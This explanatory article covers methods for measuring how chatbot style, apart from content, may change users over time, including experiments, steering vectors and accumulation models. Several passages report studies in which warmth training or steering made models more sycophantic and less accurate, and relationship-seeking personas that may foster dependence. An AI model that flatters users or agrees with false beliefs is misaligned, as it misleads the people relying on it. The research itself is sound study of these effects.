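# Measuring the Slow Effects of Chatbot Style on Populations, Apart from Content

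## What chatbot style is and what a slow population-level effect would be

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. They run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Researchers in linguistics, psychology and computer science have begun to ask whether long exposure to the style of chatbots' replies, apart from their content, changes the people who use them.

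Suppose someone asks two chatbots which planet in the Solar System is the hottest. One might reply, "Venus is the hottest planet. Its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere traps heat. Mercury is nearer the Sun but holds little heat." The other might reply, "What a lovely question! I believe it's Venus. Its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere seems to trap heat, and while Mercury is nearer the Sun, it probably holds little heat. I'm so glad you asked!" A reader learns the same astronomy from both, but the second reply is warmer, longer, less certain and more uneven in rhythm.

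Content is the claims, advice, reasons and information in a reply. Style is how the reply expresses them, including its tone, warmth, hedging, rhythm, word choice, length and layout. Stance, meaning whether a reply agrees with the user's view, stays neutral or challenges it, counts as content here. If the person had added "I think it's Mercury", the reply "You're right!" would have differed in content, however friendly it sounded.

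Style and content are not always easy to separate. Hedging, which is wording that marks uncertainty, can be either. The "probably" in the Venus reply is style, since astronomers have no real doubt on the point, but in a weather forecast the same word carries information. Changing style can also change content. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote real chatbot replies into warmer versions meant to keep the same content, then trained five language models on them. The warmer models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on factual and medical questions, and the gap grew to 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. Someone who picks a warm chatbot may therefore also get different facts, so an experimenter who wants to vary only style has to check that the content did not change.

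### Measuring five features of style

Tone, in the narrow sense, is the emotion the words convey. Researchers often measure it with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that matches a text against psychological word lists. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of how public writing portrays LLMs, used LIWC's tone scale, which runs from 0 (very negative) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (very positive).

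A reply can have a sad tone and still be warm, as in "I'm so sorry about your father." Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its replies lead users to infer good intentions, by signalling trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measure this kind of impression. They place a text after phrases such as "The friend said" or "The mentor said", and then after "The stranger said" or "The examiner said". They use GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate the probability of each combination. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability with the warm speakers to the probability with the cold ones. A text that is ten times as probable with the warm speakers scores about 2.3, and one that is equally probable with both scores 0. Four human annotators who judged the same texts agreed only moderately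 about warmth, so the score tracks an impression on which people differ.

Counting words is enough to measure hedging. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) divides the number of hedge words, such as "may", "suggests" and "roughly", by the total number of words. In the test questions it analysed, the share was between 0.6 and 1 percent. The second Venus reply has three hedges ("believe", "seems" and "probably") in 34 words, or 9 percent, and the first has none. The method is crude because a word list does not distinguish "may" used as a hedge from the name of the month.

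Verbosity is the number of words in a reply, 21 in the first and 34 in the second. Real products differ by a similar proportion. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), an analysis of 33,000 AI-generated answers, found that GPT with web search averaged 140 words, 69 percent more than Google's AI summaries.

One measurable part of rhythm is how much sentence length varies. We can measure this by dividing the standard deviation (SD) of the sentence lengths, which is their typical distance from the average, by the average length. The result is 0.23 for the first Venus reply, whose sentences have 5, 7 and 9 words, and 0.85 for the second, whose sentences have 4, 4, 21 and 5. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) applied the same idea to lines of verse and found AI poems more uniform than human ones, though this may not hold for chatbot replies. It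 calls this measure "burstiness", a name that *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses for a different quantity, the variation in how often words occur.

Software can recognise the combination of such features. The classifiers in that second burstiness study identified AI-written text from style with at least 92 percent accuracy in every domain, from scientific abstracts to Reddit posts. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared answers from three models with answers from therapists and found the models' answers longer, more hedged and slightly more positive. However, chatbots don't all share one style. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes the linguist Karolina Rudnicka's comparison of texts about diabetes from two chatbots. ChatGPT was more formal and wrote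 "glucose", while Gemini preferred "blood sugar". The features also don't vary independently. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained wrote shorter replies than the originals, 734 characters against 877 on average, the reverse of the Venus pair.

Dose and exposure describe how much of a style reaches a person. Dose is how strong the style is in the replies, for instance how high they score on warmth. Exposure is how often and for how long the person encounters it. An hour a day with a mildly warm chatbot is a low dose and a long exposure, while one evening with an effusive chatbot is a high dose and a short exposure. Whether the effects of repeated exposure add up or fade between conversations is an empirical question.

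### What could change in a person

The most direct possible effect is on the person's own language. Someone who reads hedged, even-toned paragraphs all day may start to write them. The change counts as carry-over only if it remains in unassisted language, meaning speech or writing that no AI tool wrote, edited or scripted. An email that ChatGPT polished can't show carry-over, because its style may come from ChatGPT.

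A second kind of outcome is feelings and attachment, such as how lonely a person is or how much they would miss the chatbot if it vanished. Cheng and colleagues point to earlier research that links warmth and social closeness in a machine's language to emotional dependence. In their own data, however, users on the whole preferred the less human-like replies across more than 400,000 examples, and participants in a smaller study found that pleasantries like "happy to help" made answers wordier and less informative. Liking a style is different from being changed by it, so a chatbot company's preference ratings, which record a reaction to one reply, are a poor guide to a user's state half a year later.

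Studies of trust need to measure both how much people rely on a chatbot and whether that reliance is justified. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer raises their error rates. If warmth also raises trust, users would rely most on the less accurate models.

The last outcome is what people expect of one another. A chatbot answers at once, at length and without visible impatience, and someone used to that might come to read a friend's two-word message as cold. This idea is more speculative than the other three, and text analysis alone could not settle it. Researchers would also have to ask people about their interactions with friends, partners and colleagues, or observe those interactions.

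### Shifts in the average and losses of spread

An effect on a population is a change in how one of these outcomes is distributed across many people. The average can move, the differences between people can shrink, or both can happen. The table gives hedge words per 1,000 words in the unassisted writing of five imaginary people, before any of them has used a chatbot and after each of two kinds of change.

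| Writer | Before | Average shifts | Spread narrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| D | 14 | 18 | 12 |
| E | 18 | 22 | 14 |
| Average | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

In the third column, everyone hedges more, but the writers differ from one another as much as before. In the last column, the average is unchanged, but the spread has halved because blunt writers hedge more and cautious ones hedge less. A study that compared only averages would miss this change.

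A single process can produce both patterns. Suppose each writer moves halfway towards the chatbot's rate. If the chatbot uses 10 hedges per 1,000 words, the writers end up at the rates in the last column. If it uses 20, the five writers end up at 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19, so the average rises to 15 and the spread halves. With two popular chatbots with different styles, writers might instead form two clusters.

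Homogenization is a fall in the differences between people's texts, whatever happens to the average. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) suggests how chatbots could cause it. A model that predicts the next word favours probable continuations over rare ones, and people who rely on a few such models for their writing absorb the common patterns and pass them on. The same review cites falling stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific writing. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* reports on a University of Southern California study, overseen by Dehghani, that found a sharp drop in the diversity of writing styles after ChatGPT's release. The Reuters Institute's article, written when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, still found little evidence of homogenization. Even a well-documented drop would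 not establish carry-over, because variety in published text also falls when people paste in what a chatbot wrote.

### Effect size and the logic of an experiment

Hedges per 1,000 words, loneliness scores and trust ratings come in different units. Researchers make them comparable by dividing the change in an average by the SD across people, and the result is an effect size. In the table the average rose by 4 and the SD was 5.7, an effect of 0.7 SD, which is large. An effect of 0.2 SD would take a person from the middle of the population to a level that 58 percent of people used to fall below. At 0.05 SD the figure is 52 percent, and neither the person nor their friends would notice. (Not every scaled number is of this kind. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures how far AI text departs from human text in units of the normal variation between consecutive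 passages by humans, so its scores describe texts and do not convert into differences between people.)

The cleanest way to find out whether a style caused a change is random assignment, in which chance decides who gets the warm chatbot and who gets the cool one. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average in age, mood, writing habits and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between them then comes from the chatbots or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

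Without random assignment, other factors confound the results by influencing both the exposure and the outcome, or by changing at the same time. Lonely people may seek out warm chatbots, in which case users of warm chatbots will be lonelier than other people even if the chatbots have no effect on them. Words also go in and out of fashion without any influence from machines, and the computational linguist Tom Juzek told the Reuters Institute that "causality is really hard to show" when a word that chatbots favour becomes more common.

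Spillover, in which a chatbot's effect reaches non-users through users, is a separate problem that can affect even a randomized trial. Dehghani told Axios that people who do not use LLMs also start to write more like them, to sound as authoritative. Suppose the chatbot's users in a trial shift by 0.10 SD, and their colleagues in the comparison group shift by 0.04 SD from reading the users' emails. The estimated effect would be 0.06 SD, which understates the change in the population because both groups shifted.

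### Why very small shifts could matter

OpenAI's consumer product lead, Adam Fry, said ChatGPT has 1.2 billion active users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Many people presumably use both, so the combined audience is smaller than 2.2 billion, but even one audience of this size has little precedent for a single manner of speaking. Most influences on how people talk and feel pull in different directions and partly cancel out. One person has a blunt boss, for example, and another has an effusive sister. A widely used model pulls many people in the same direction, and a company can change its default style for all of them within days.

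Suppose that scores for emotional dependence on chatbots follow a bell curve, and that clinicians worry about anyone more than 2 standard deviations (SD) above the current average, which is 2.28 percent of people. If a slightly warmer default style raised everyone's score by 0.05 SD, a shift too small to detect in any one person, the share above that threshold would rise to 2.56 percent. Among a billion users, that is about 2.8 million more people.

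The effect supposed here may not exist, and if it doesn't, the number of users doesn't matter. The true shift might also fade within a week of the last conversation, run in the opposite direction, or be welcome. Sourati and colleagues note that AI help can make messages more efficient and more positive. The large number of users is a reason to look for small effects, but these are hard to detect. A simple randomized trial needs about 6,300 people in each of its two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 SD at the usual standard of statistical significance. Records of a billion users could measure a difference of that size very precisely, but without random assignment the difference might reflect only who chose which chatbot.

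## How experiments separate style from content

Random assignment can show that a warm chatbot and a cool one affect people differently, but not that warmth is the reason. The warm chatbot may also make different claims, write shorter answers or agree more often. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to define precisely which effect they are looking for and change the style without changing the rest of the reply.

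### The effect of style at fixed content

Let Y(s, c) be the outcome a person would have after replies with style s and content c. The outcome could be a trust rating, a loneliness score or the rate of hedges in the person's unassisted emails. Nobody lives through both versions of the same months, so researchers compare averages across groups. The effect of moving from a cool style s0 to a warm style s1 at fixed content is

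E[Y(s1, c) − Y(s0, c)],

where E stands for the average over people. The total effect also includes whatever the new style does to the content. If C(s) is the content a chatbot produces when it has style s, the total effect is

E[Y(s1, C(s1)) − Y(s0, C(s0))].

The table gives invented average trust ratings, from 0 to 100, for a case in which the warm chatbot makes more errors.

| | Content of the cool chatbot | Content of the warm chatbot |
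|---|---|---|
| Cool style | 50 | 41 |
| Warm style | 56 | 52 |

A trial of the two unmodified chatbots would compare 52 with 50 and find a total effect of 2 points. This combines a rise of 6 points from the warm style with a fall of 4 from the extra errors. The effect of style also depends on which content is held fixed. With the error-ridden content it is 11 points rather than 6, perhaps because friendliness matters more when the answers are poor. A company choosing a default style needs to know the total effect, but testing whether style changes people by itself requires measuring the effect at fixed content.

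Both s and c have to stand for features of a text rather than its exact wording. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, give the example of a university that wants course descriptions to attract more students. Almost every description occurs only once, so there is no group of courses from which to estimate its effect, and nobody would want to give every course the same description. It is more useful to study a feature that many descriptions share, such as whether they are formal or conversational. The analyst also has to decide which parts must stay fixed. In this example the topic and prerequisites are fixed content, since a lecturer can't change the subject of a course to make it more popular.

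A writer may intend one style and a reader may perceive another. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, separate the two using complaints to companies. The writer may intend to be polite, but how fast the company responds depends on whether the employee who reads the complaint finds it polite. Researchers usually have only a label from a word list or a classifier, and observe neither the writer's intention nor the reader's impression.

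The effect of intended politeness equals the effect of perceived politeness if readers recognise the intention and two statistical conditions hold. The text has to contain everything that influences both the reader's impression and the outcome, and polite and impolite complaints both have to occur whatever the other properties of the text. Errors in the labels then shrink the estimate. If the effect is the same for every text, the shrunken estimate is

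true effect × (1 − ε0 − ε1),

where ε0 is the share of texts labelled polite that readers don't find polite, and ε1 is the share labelled impolite that they do. With 10 percent errors of each kind, a true effect of 0.10 SD would look like 0.08. In simulations with Amazon reviews, Pryzant and colleagues found that estimates could become unreliable when the labels were less than 80 percent accurate.

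In a randomized chatbot trial, researchers know which style they assigned to each participant, so they don't need a classifier to identify it. They still need to ask participants how warm the chatbot seemed, because if a "warm" chatbot has no effect, the reason could be that warmth doesn't matter or that users found the chatbot insincere.

### Rewriting a fixed reply

The most direct way to hold content fixed is to write a reply once and have an LLM restyle it. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024) define the treatment as the rewriting, so they compare a post with, for example, an angrier version of it. They warn that researchers should validate each rewriting instruction, for instance with human annotators, because an LLM may change more than the intended feature.

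The warmth study by Ibrahim and colleagues from the previous section began with such rewrites. An earlier version, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the full prompts. The prompt for warm rewrites includes instructions to preserve every fact, add little length, avoid emojis, and use contractions and an inclusive "we". It also includes instructions to offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings, which are harder to classify as pure style because a phrase like "you'll get through this" makes a prediction and one like "you're right to be upset" takes a stance.

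Ibrahim and colleagues checked 50 warm and 50 cold rewrites by hand, out of 3,667 replies. A sample that small can miss rare failures. If 2 percent of the warm rewrites (about 73) had altered a fact, a sample of 50 would have had a 36 percent chance of including none of them. A stricter check would have people list the claims in each version, without knowing which is which, and then compare the lists.

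Even a rewrite that preserves every claim can change features nobody asked the LLM to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever its instructions. They were studying reward models, which score chatbot replies and help to train chatbots. One test used a feature that should not affect the score, whether a film review began with a vowel or a consonant. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite every review to begin with the other kind of letter.

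One review that began with a vowel and contained typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and this version scored −5.6. The typos caused the 2-point difference, but a reader comparing only these two versions would attribute it to the opening vowel. Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting the rewrite. GPT-4o turned the clean consonant version back into a vowel version, which also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because GPT-4o had cleaned up both. As the researchers added more typos, estimates from single rewrites drifted further from zero, while those from double rewrites stayed close to it.

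The correction depends on two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewriting, and their effect on the outcome must simply add to the effect of the feature under study. The typo example meets both, but warmth may not. An LLM that makes a reply warmer tends to add phrases, and one that makes it cooler tends to delete them, so a difference in length would remain after the second rewrite. Typos might also do more harm to a cool reply than to a warm one. Reber and colleagues tested the method on software that scores text, and human readers may react differently. Trials with people should still give both groups rewritten replies, because otherwise the comparison is partly between text that an LLM has polished and text that it has not.

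### System prompts and fine-tuning

For a single exchange, it is enough to rewrite a reply in a different style while keeping its content the same. In a live conversation, the chatbot has to answer unforeseen messages, and the simplest way to set its style is with a system prompt, a set of instructions it receives before the conversation begins. The chatbot then writes each answer afresh, so the content can change along with the style.

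In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) measured how much prompting a model to be warm can change its content. A prompt for general warmth lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trivia questions from 73.2 to 62.0 percent. The same prompt halved the score of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on medical reasoning, from 43.4 to 21.7 percent, but raised its score on school mathematics from 39.0 to 64.6 percent, probably because the detailed prompt also helped it to reason. GPT-4o-mini got its best trivia score with a prompt that reserved warmth for emotional messages. The side effects of a warm prompt therefore depend on the model, the task and the wording, and even their direction is hard to predict.

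Users can also override a style set by a prompt. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, for example by telling the chatbot to act more like a tool. When a prompt had set the chatbot's style, scores for that style fell by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. In a real trial, such requests would make the two groups more alike.

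Fine-tuning builds a style into the model itself by continuing its training on examples of that style. The best-known evidence that style can alter content comes from this method. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned models to be warmer, and the models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rates averaged 11.9 points higher than those of the original models.

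To test whether the additional training caused these errors regardless of its style, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. The shorter length of the warm replies did not explain the errors either, since a statistical adjustment for length narrowed the overall gap by less than half a point. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

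Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth is the root cause. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, roughly ten times as many as in the original study, and added a control group trained on ChatGPT's original replies. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on three question sets that both teams used.

| Model | Questions | Original replies | Warm replies |
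|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Misconceptions | −9 | −9 |
| | Trivia | −2 | −6 |
| | Medicine | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Misconceptions | −9 | −6 |
| | Trivia | −5 | −9 |
| | Medicine | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Misconceptions | −3 | −2 |
| | Trivia | −14 | −5 |
| | Medicine | −10 | −9 |

The average loss is 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones, so warmth did not add to the loss in these models. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the long, varied training conversations and the short factual questions in the tests. When they trained the models on 4,803 examples closer to the test questions, most of the losses shrank or disappeared, even with warm replies.

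The two results are compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on larger models and with far less training, and small models with heavy training may lose accuracy whatever the style. Mismatched training can't explain the fall in GPT-4o-mini's trivia score, however, because that model received only a prompt. The effect of warmth on accuracy varies, but warmth changes the factual content of answers often enough that researchers have to test the chatbots used in their own trial. If they use fine-tuning, both groups should get a fine-tuned model, because comparing a warm fine-tuned model with an untouched original mixes the effects of warmth with those of the training.

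### Steering vectors

Researchers can also intervene inside the model while it writes. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector v is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations a at one layer:

a′ = a + λv.

The multiplier λ controls how strongly the model expresses the trait. When λ is 0, the model behaves as usual. Positive values strengthen the trait, and negative values push the model towards the opposite trait.

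Kirk and colleagues made a vector for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, which they later used in a month-long trial. They first had three LLMs write test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one, and ended up with 15,896 training examples. The training then searched for the v that minimises

−E[log σ(dβ(R₁ − R₀))].

Here R₁ is the change in the log probability of the relationship-seeking reply when dv is added to the activations, and R₀ is the same change for the avoiding reply. d is randomly +1 or −1, the constant β limits how far the model departs from its normal behaviour, and the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls if adding the vector v (d = +1) makes the relationship-seeking reply more likely relative to the avoiding one, or if subtracting it (d = −1) makes that reply relatively less likely, so the same vector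 can be used to push the model either way.

The team trained 32 steering vectors on two sizes of Llama 3.1, at various layers. They chose one for layer 31 of the larger model because it changed the model's behaviour strongly with little loss of coherence. Increasing the vector's multiplier, λ, by one unit raised the relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points, compared with 0.78 for an equivalent step in prompts to GPT-4o and 1.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When simulated users asked for another style, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points, but this test used multipliers of ±1.5, while participants encountered at most ±1.

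Content can change even when the dose is finely controlled. On most of 12 standard tests, the steered model stayed within 2 to 5 percent of its normal performance for multipliers between −1 and 1. But its sycophancy score rose from 36.9 percent at −1.5 to 88.6 percent at +1.5, which is a change in stance and so in content. Kirk and colleagues also included claims of lived experience, which are content, in their definition of the target behaviour, relationship-seeking. Their vector therefore varies a whole social persona, of which warm style is one part.

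Steering can do much worse damage. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting across five kinds of behaviour, including imitating public figures. The average score for staying on topic was 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 with two kinds of prompt, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. Checking one vector also doesn't establish what effects another will have. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that two methods aimed at the same type of false statement in Llama-3.1-8B had opposite side effects on a different type. Researchers need to test the exact vector, model and range of doses that their participants will encounter.

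### Adjusting for what else changed

If the checks show that the warm replies in an experiment are also longer and contain more advice, an analyst might try to remove these differences afterwards by comparing warm and cool replies that are otherwise alike. Analysts often represent the other features of a reply with a text embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar lists.

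*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows that controlling for content with a text embedding can fail in two opposite ways. A rich embedding captures warmth along with everything else, so the probability that a reply is warm, given its embedding, is either 0 or 1. The analyst then has no cool reply with the same embedding to compare with a warm one. A weak embedding avoids this problem because it misses much of the text. But if it misses the amount of advice, the analyst mistakes the effect of the advice for an effect of warmth.

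Their remedy is residualization, which removes information about the treatment from the embedding before the analyst uses it as a control. A model predicts each number in the embedding from the treatment alone. With two groups, this prediction is essentially the group's average. The analyst subtracts it and keeps the remainder, called the residual. The residuals still describe how each reply differs from others in its group, but they contain much less information about which group it belongs to, so warm and cool replies can again resemble one another. The analyst then uses the residuals to predict both the outcome and the treatment, and estimates the effect from the parts of each that the residuals don't predict.

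Suppose one number in the embedding is the length of the reply, and warm replies average 40 words while cool ones average 30. A warm reply of 44 words and a cool reply of 34 both have a residual of +4, so the method treats them as a match even though they differ by ten words. Feldman and colleagues prove that the error from such leftover differences is at most 2Lδ, where δ is the size of the remaining difference between the groups and L is the most that the outcome can change per unit of difference. If each extra word could shift the outcome by at most 0.005 SD, a ten-word difference would allow an error of up to 0.10 SD, twice the small effect considered in the previous section.

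To test the method, the team had three language models generate 607,500 steered texts based on comments at council meetings, political advertisements and Reddit posts. They then simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5. Residualized embeddings gave far smaller errors than full ones, but the test favoured the method because the formula for the outcomes used the residualized embeddings. The average differences between groups that residualization removes, such as the ten words above, did not affect the simulated outcomes, but they might affect real readers. Residualization makes a comparison possible again, but it is still best to avoid the systematic side effects of a style when writing the replies.

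### Where the separation breaks down

Some hedges carry information, which limits how far experiments can separate style from content. Removing "probably" from "This mushroom is probably safe to eat" changes the message. One response is to vary hedges only where the facts are beyond doubt, as in the Venus replies. But someone who asks which planet is hottest doesn't know that the answer is certain, and may take "probably" as a sign that astronomers disagree. Pryzant and colleagues' distinction between intention and perception applies here too, because readers may treat as content a hedge that the writer meant only as style.

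Researchers can check whether two versions of a claim convey the same confidence by asking readers of each how likely the claim is to be true. If the answers differ, the two groups received different information. In a stricter design, researchers treat confidence as content and vary only its wording, for example "it may rain" against "there's some chance of rain", after checking that readers infer the same probability from both. This design can show whether people pick up a phrase, but not whether a generally tentative chatbot makes people more tentative, because it holds tentativeness fixed.

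Length raises a similar problem, since longer replies usually contain more reasons, examples or warnings. In Ibrahim and colleagues' data, each additional 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower. An experimenter can lengthen a reply without adding claims, but only through repetition, pleasantries or roundabout phrasing, and readers may react to this padding more than to the length. A better design varies the number of claims and the number of words per claim separately. Comparing four versions of a reply, with few or many claims and terse or wordy phrasing, would show how much each factor contributes to the effect of a long answer.

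A chatbot's style can change the content of a conversation, even if the chatbot never changes a fact, because the user also supplies content. Suppose two people send the same first message about a bad day at work and get the same suggestions in different styles. The person with the warm chatbot may go on to talk about a divorce, while the person with the cool one asks for help with an email. If each exchange had a 5 percent chance of turning the warm conversation to a topic it would not otherwise have reached, 64 percent of warm conversations would have diverged after 20 exchanges. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, users of the relationship-seeking versions said they felt more comfortable sharing personal information, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, which hints that this happens.

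This kind of divergence differs from the extra factual errors a chatbot makes because it is warm. Those errors are a side effect of how the researchers produced the style, and better engineering might remove them. The talk about the divorce is an effect of the style on the user, so an analysis that adjusted for it would discard part of what the style does. Researchers could prevent the divergence by having everyone read the same scripted conversation, but then nobody would be using a chatbot in the ordinary sense.

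A live trial can still separate style from content if one model drafts every reply without knowing the user's group and a second restyles the draft as warm or cool before the user sees it. The same message after the same history would then get the same content in either group, apart from restyling errors, although the histories would diverge. To check for those errors, the researchers could feed recorded conversations from each group through both versions and compare the claims in the replies. Any difference would come from the chatbots, because the users' messages would be identical. With these checks, a trial lasting months can estimate the effect of changing a chatbot's style rule while keeping its content rules the same, but not the effect of style with every topic held fixed, because users choose the topics.

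## How repeated exposure adds up, fades or levels off

A trial that separates style from content can still miss a slow effect if it ends too soon. How long it needs to run depends on how much of the effect persists between conversations. If a warm chatbot shifts a person slightly on Monday and the shift is gone by Tuesday, a year of daily use has hardly more effect than a single day. But if most of the shift remains at the next conversation, tiny changes can add up to a large one.

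### A simple model of accumulation

The simplest description of this process is

y(t) = ρ·y(t−1) + β.

Here y(t) is the effect of the style on a person just after session t, in SD. Each session adds β, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the share of the existing effect that survives until the next session. For someone who starts from zero, the effect after n sessions is

y(n) = β(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is below 1, ρⁿ shrinks towards zero as the number of sessions n grows, and the effect approaches a ceiling of β/(1 − ρ). At the ceiling, each session adds as much as the person loses between sessions. If ρ is 1, nothing fades and there is no ceiling.

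The table shows the effect, in SD, for three invented cases. In each, a daily session adds 0.01 SD, a fifth of the small shift considered in the first section.

| Sessions | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.128 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.199 | 1.000 |

When half of the effect fades overnight, it nearly reaches its limit of 0.02 SD within a week. When only 5 percent fades, the effect is about 0.13 SD after 20 sessions and approaches 0.2 SD, ten times the limit with half fading. The last column, which assumes no fading, can't stay accurate for long, since three years of daily use would move the average person by 11 SD.

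The value of ρ depends on the gap between sessions. Someone who keeps 95 percent of an effect after a day keeps 70 percent after a week, so the ceiling for weekly use would be only 0.03 SD. In this model, ρ also determines how quickly the effect fades once a person stops, so an effect that builds up slowly fades slowly too. At 0.95 a day, half of it disappears in about two weeks.

The model treats the amount of use as fixed, but an effect can change how much a person uses a medium. *Temporal dynamics of media and communication processes* (Xu, Li and colleagues) combined 223 effect sizes from 103 studies and found support for reciprocal relationships between media use and its effects. If people who grow attached to a chatbot talk to it for longer, so that each session adds β plus a fraction k of the existing effect, the ceiling becomes β/(1 − ρ − k). With ρ at 0.95, a k of 0.02 raises the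 ceiling from 0.2 to 0.33 SD, and a k of 0.05 removes it.

### How many people a study needs

The size of an effect determines how many people researchers need to detect it. Suppose two groups of n people use chatbots with different styles. The difference between the groups' averages varies by chance, with a standard error of √(2/n) SD. By the usual standard, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 percent chance of exceeding that threshold, the true difference d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, which makes 2.80 in all. So d = 2.80 × √(2/n), and solving for n gives

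n = 2 × 2.80²/d² ≈ 15.7/d².

Detecting the 0.01 SD effect of one session requires about 157,000 people per group, while detecting the ceiling of 0.2 SD requires about 392. If ρ is 0.5, the effect never exceeds 0.02 SD, so even a trial lasting years would need about 39,000 people per group.

A single-session study can't distinguish these two cases, however many people take part, because the effect after one session is 0.01 SD in both. Measuring the same people again the next day wouldn't help much. The remaining effects would be 0.0095 and 0.005 SD, and distinguishing them would take about 775,000 people per group. After 20 sessions, the effects would be 0.128 and 0.020 SD, and about 1,340 people per group would be enough.

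Most experiments are far smaller than this. With 200 people in each group, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 SD. If it detects no effect after one conversation, the style might still move daily users by 0.2 SD within a few months, or it might never have any effect.

### Cultivation research

Researchers have looked for the accumulated effects of television since the 1970s. According to George Gerbner's cultivation theory, long-term viewing shapes people's beliefs about the world. Gerbner argued that television repeated the same images and values in every kind of programme, so how many hours people watched mattered more than which programmes they chose. The theory is more relevant to chatbots than most research on persuasion, because a chatbot's style also recurs whatever the topic.

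Rossmann and Brosius (2004), in *The problem of causality in cultivation research*, describe how Gerbner tested the cultivation hypothesis. Researchers count how often things appear on television, compare this with reality, and then question heavy and light viewers. One question asked what proportion of the population is involved in fighting crime. The answer was 10 percent based on television and 1 percent based on reality. Heavy viewers gave higher estimates than light viewers and were also more anxious and more afraid of violence.

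Later studies mostly find effects in the same direction, but weak ones. *Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) combined 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples and found an overall effect of .107. If this is read as a correlation, someone who watches 1 SD more television than average would be about 0.11 SD closer to the beliefs that television suggests, and viewing would account for about 1 percent of the variation in those beliefs.

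The figure has stayed much the same for five decades, despite large changes in television. Total viewing also predicted beliefs better than viewing of particular genres, as Gerbner would have expected, although this advantage has weakened over time. Studies with smaller samples reported larger effects. That pattern often arises when small studies with weak results go unpublished, so the true association may be lower than .107.

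Without random assignment, this correlation does not establish that television changed anyone. Rossmann and Brosius point out that anxious people may stay at home and watch more, and that older people tend both to be more anxious and to watch more. A third factor such as age doesn't need a strong correlation with either viewing or fear to explain the link between them. If age correlated at 0.33 with each, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.11 between viewing and fear, about as large as the whole cultivation effect. Gerbner's team found that the link survived statistical adjustment for other variables in some cases, but not consistently.

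Television's effects were hard to measure by comparing viewers with non-viewers, because almost everyone watched and the few who didn't differed from viewers in many other ways. Chatbot research is heading for the same problem. As chatbots spread, people who have never used one will become a more unusual group, and many of them will still encounter chatbot style indirectly.

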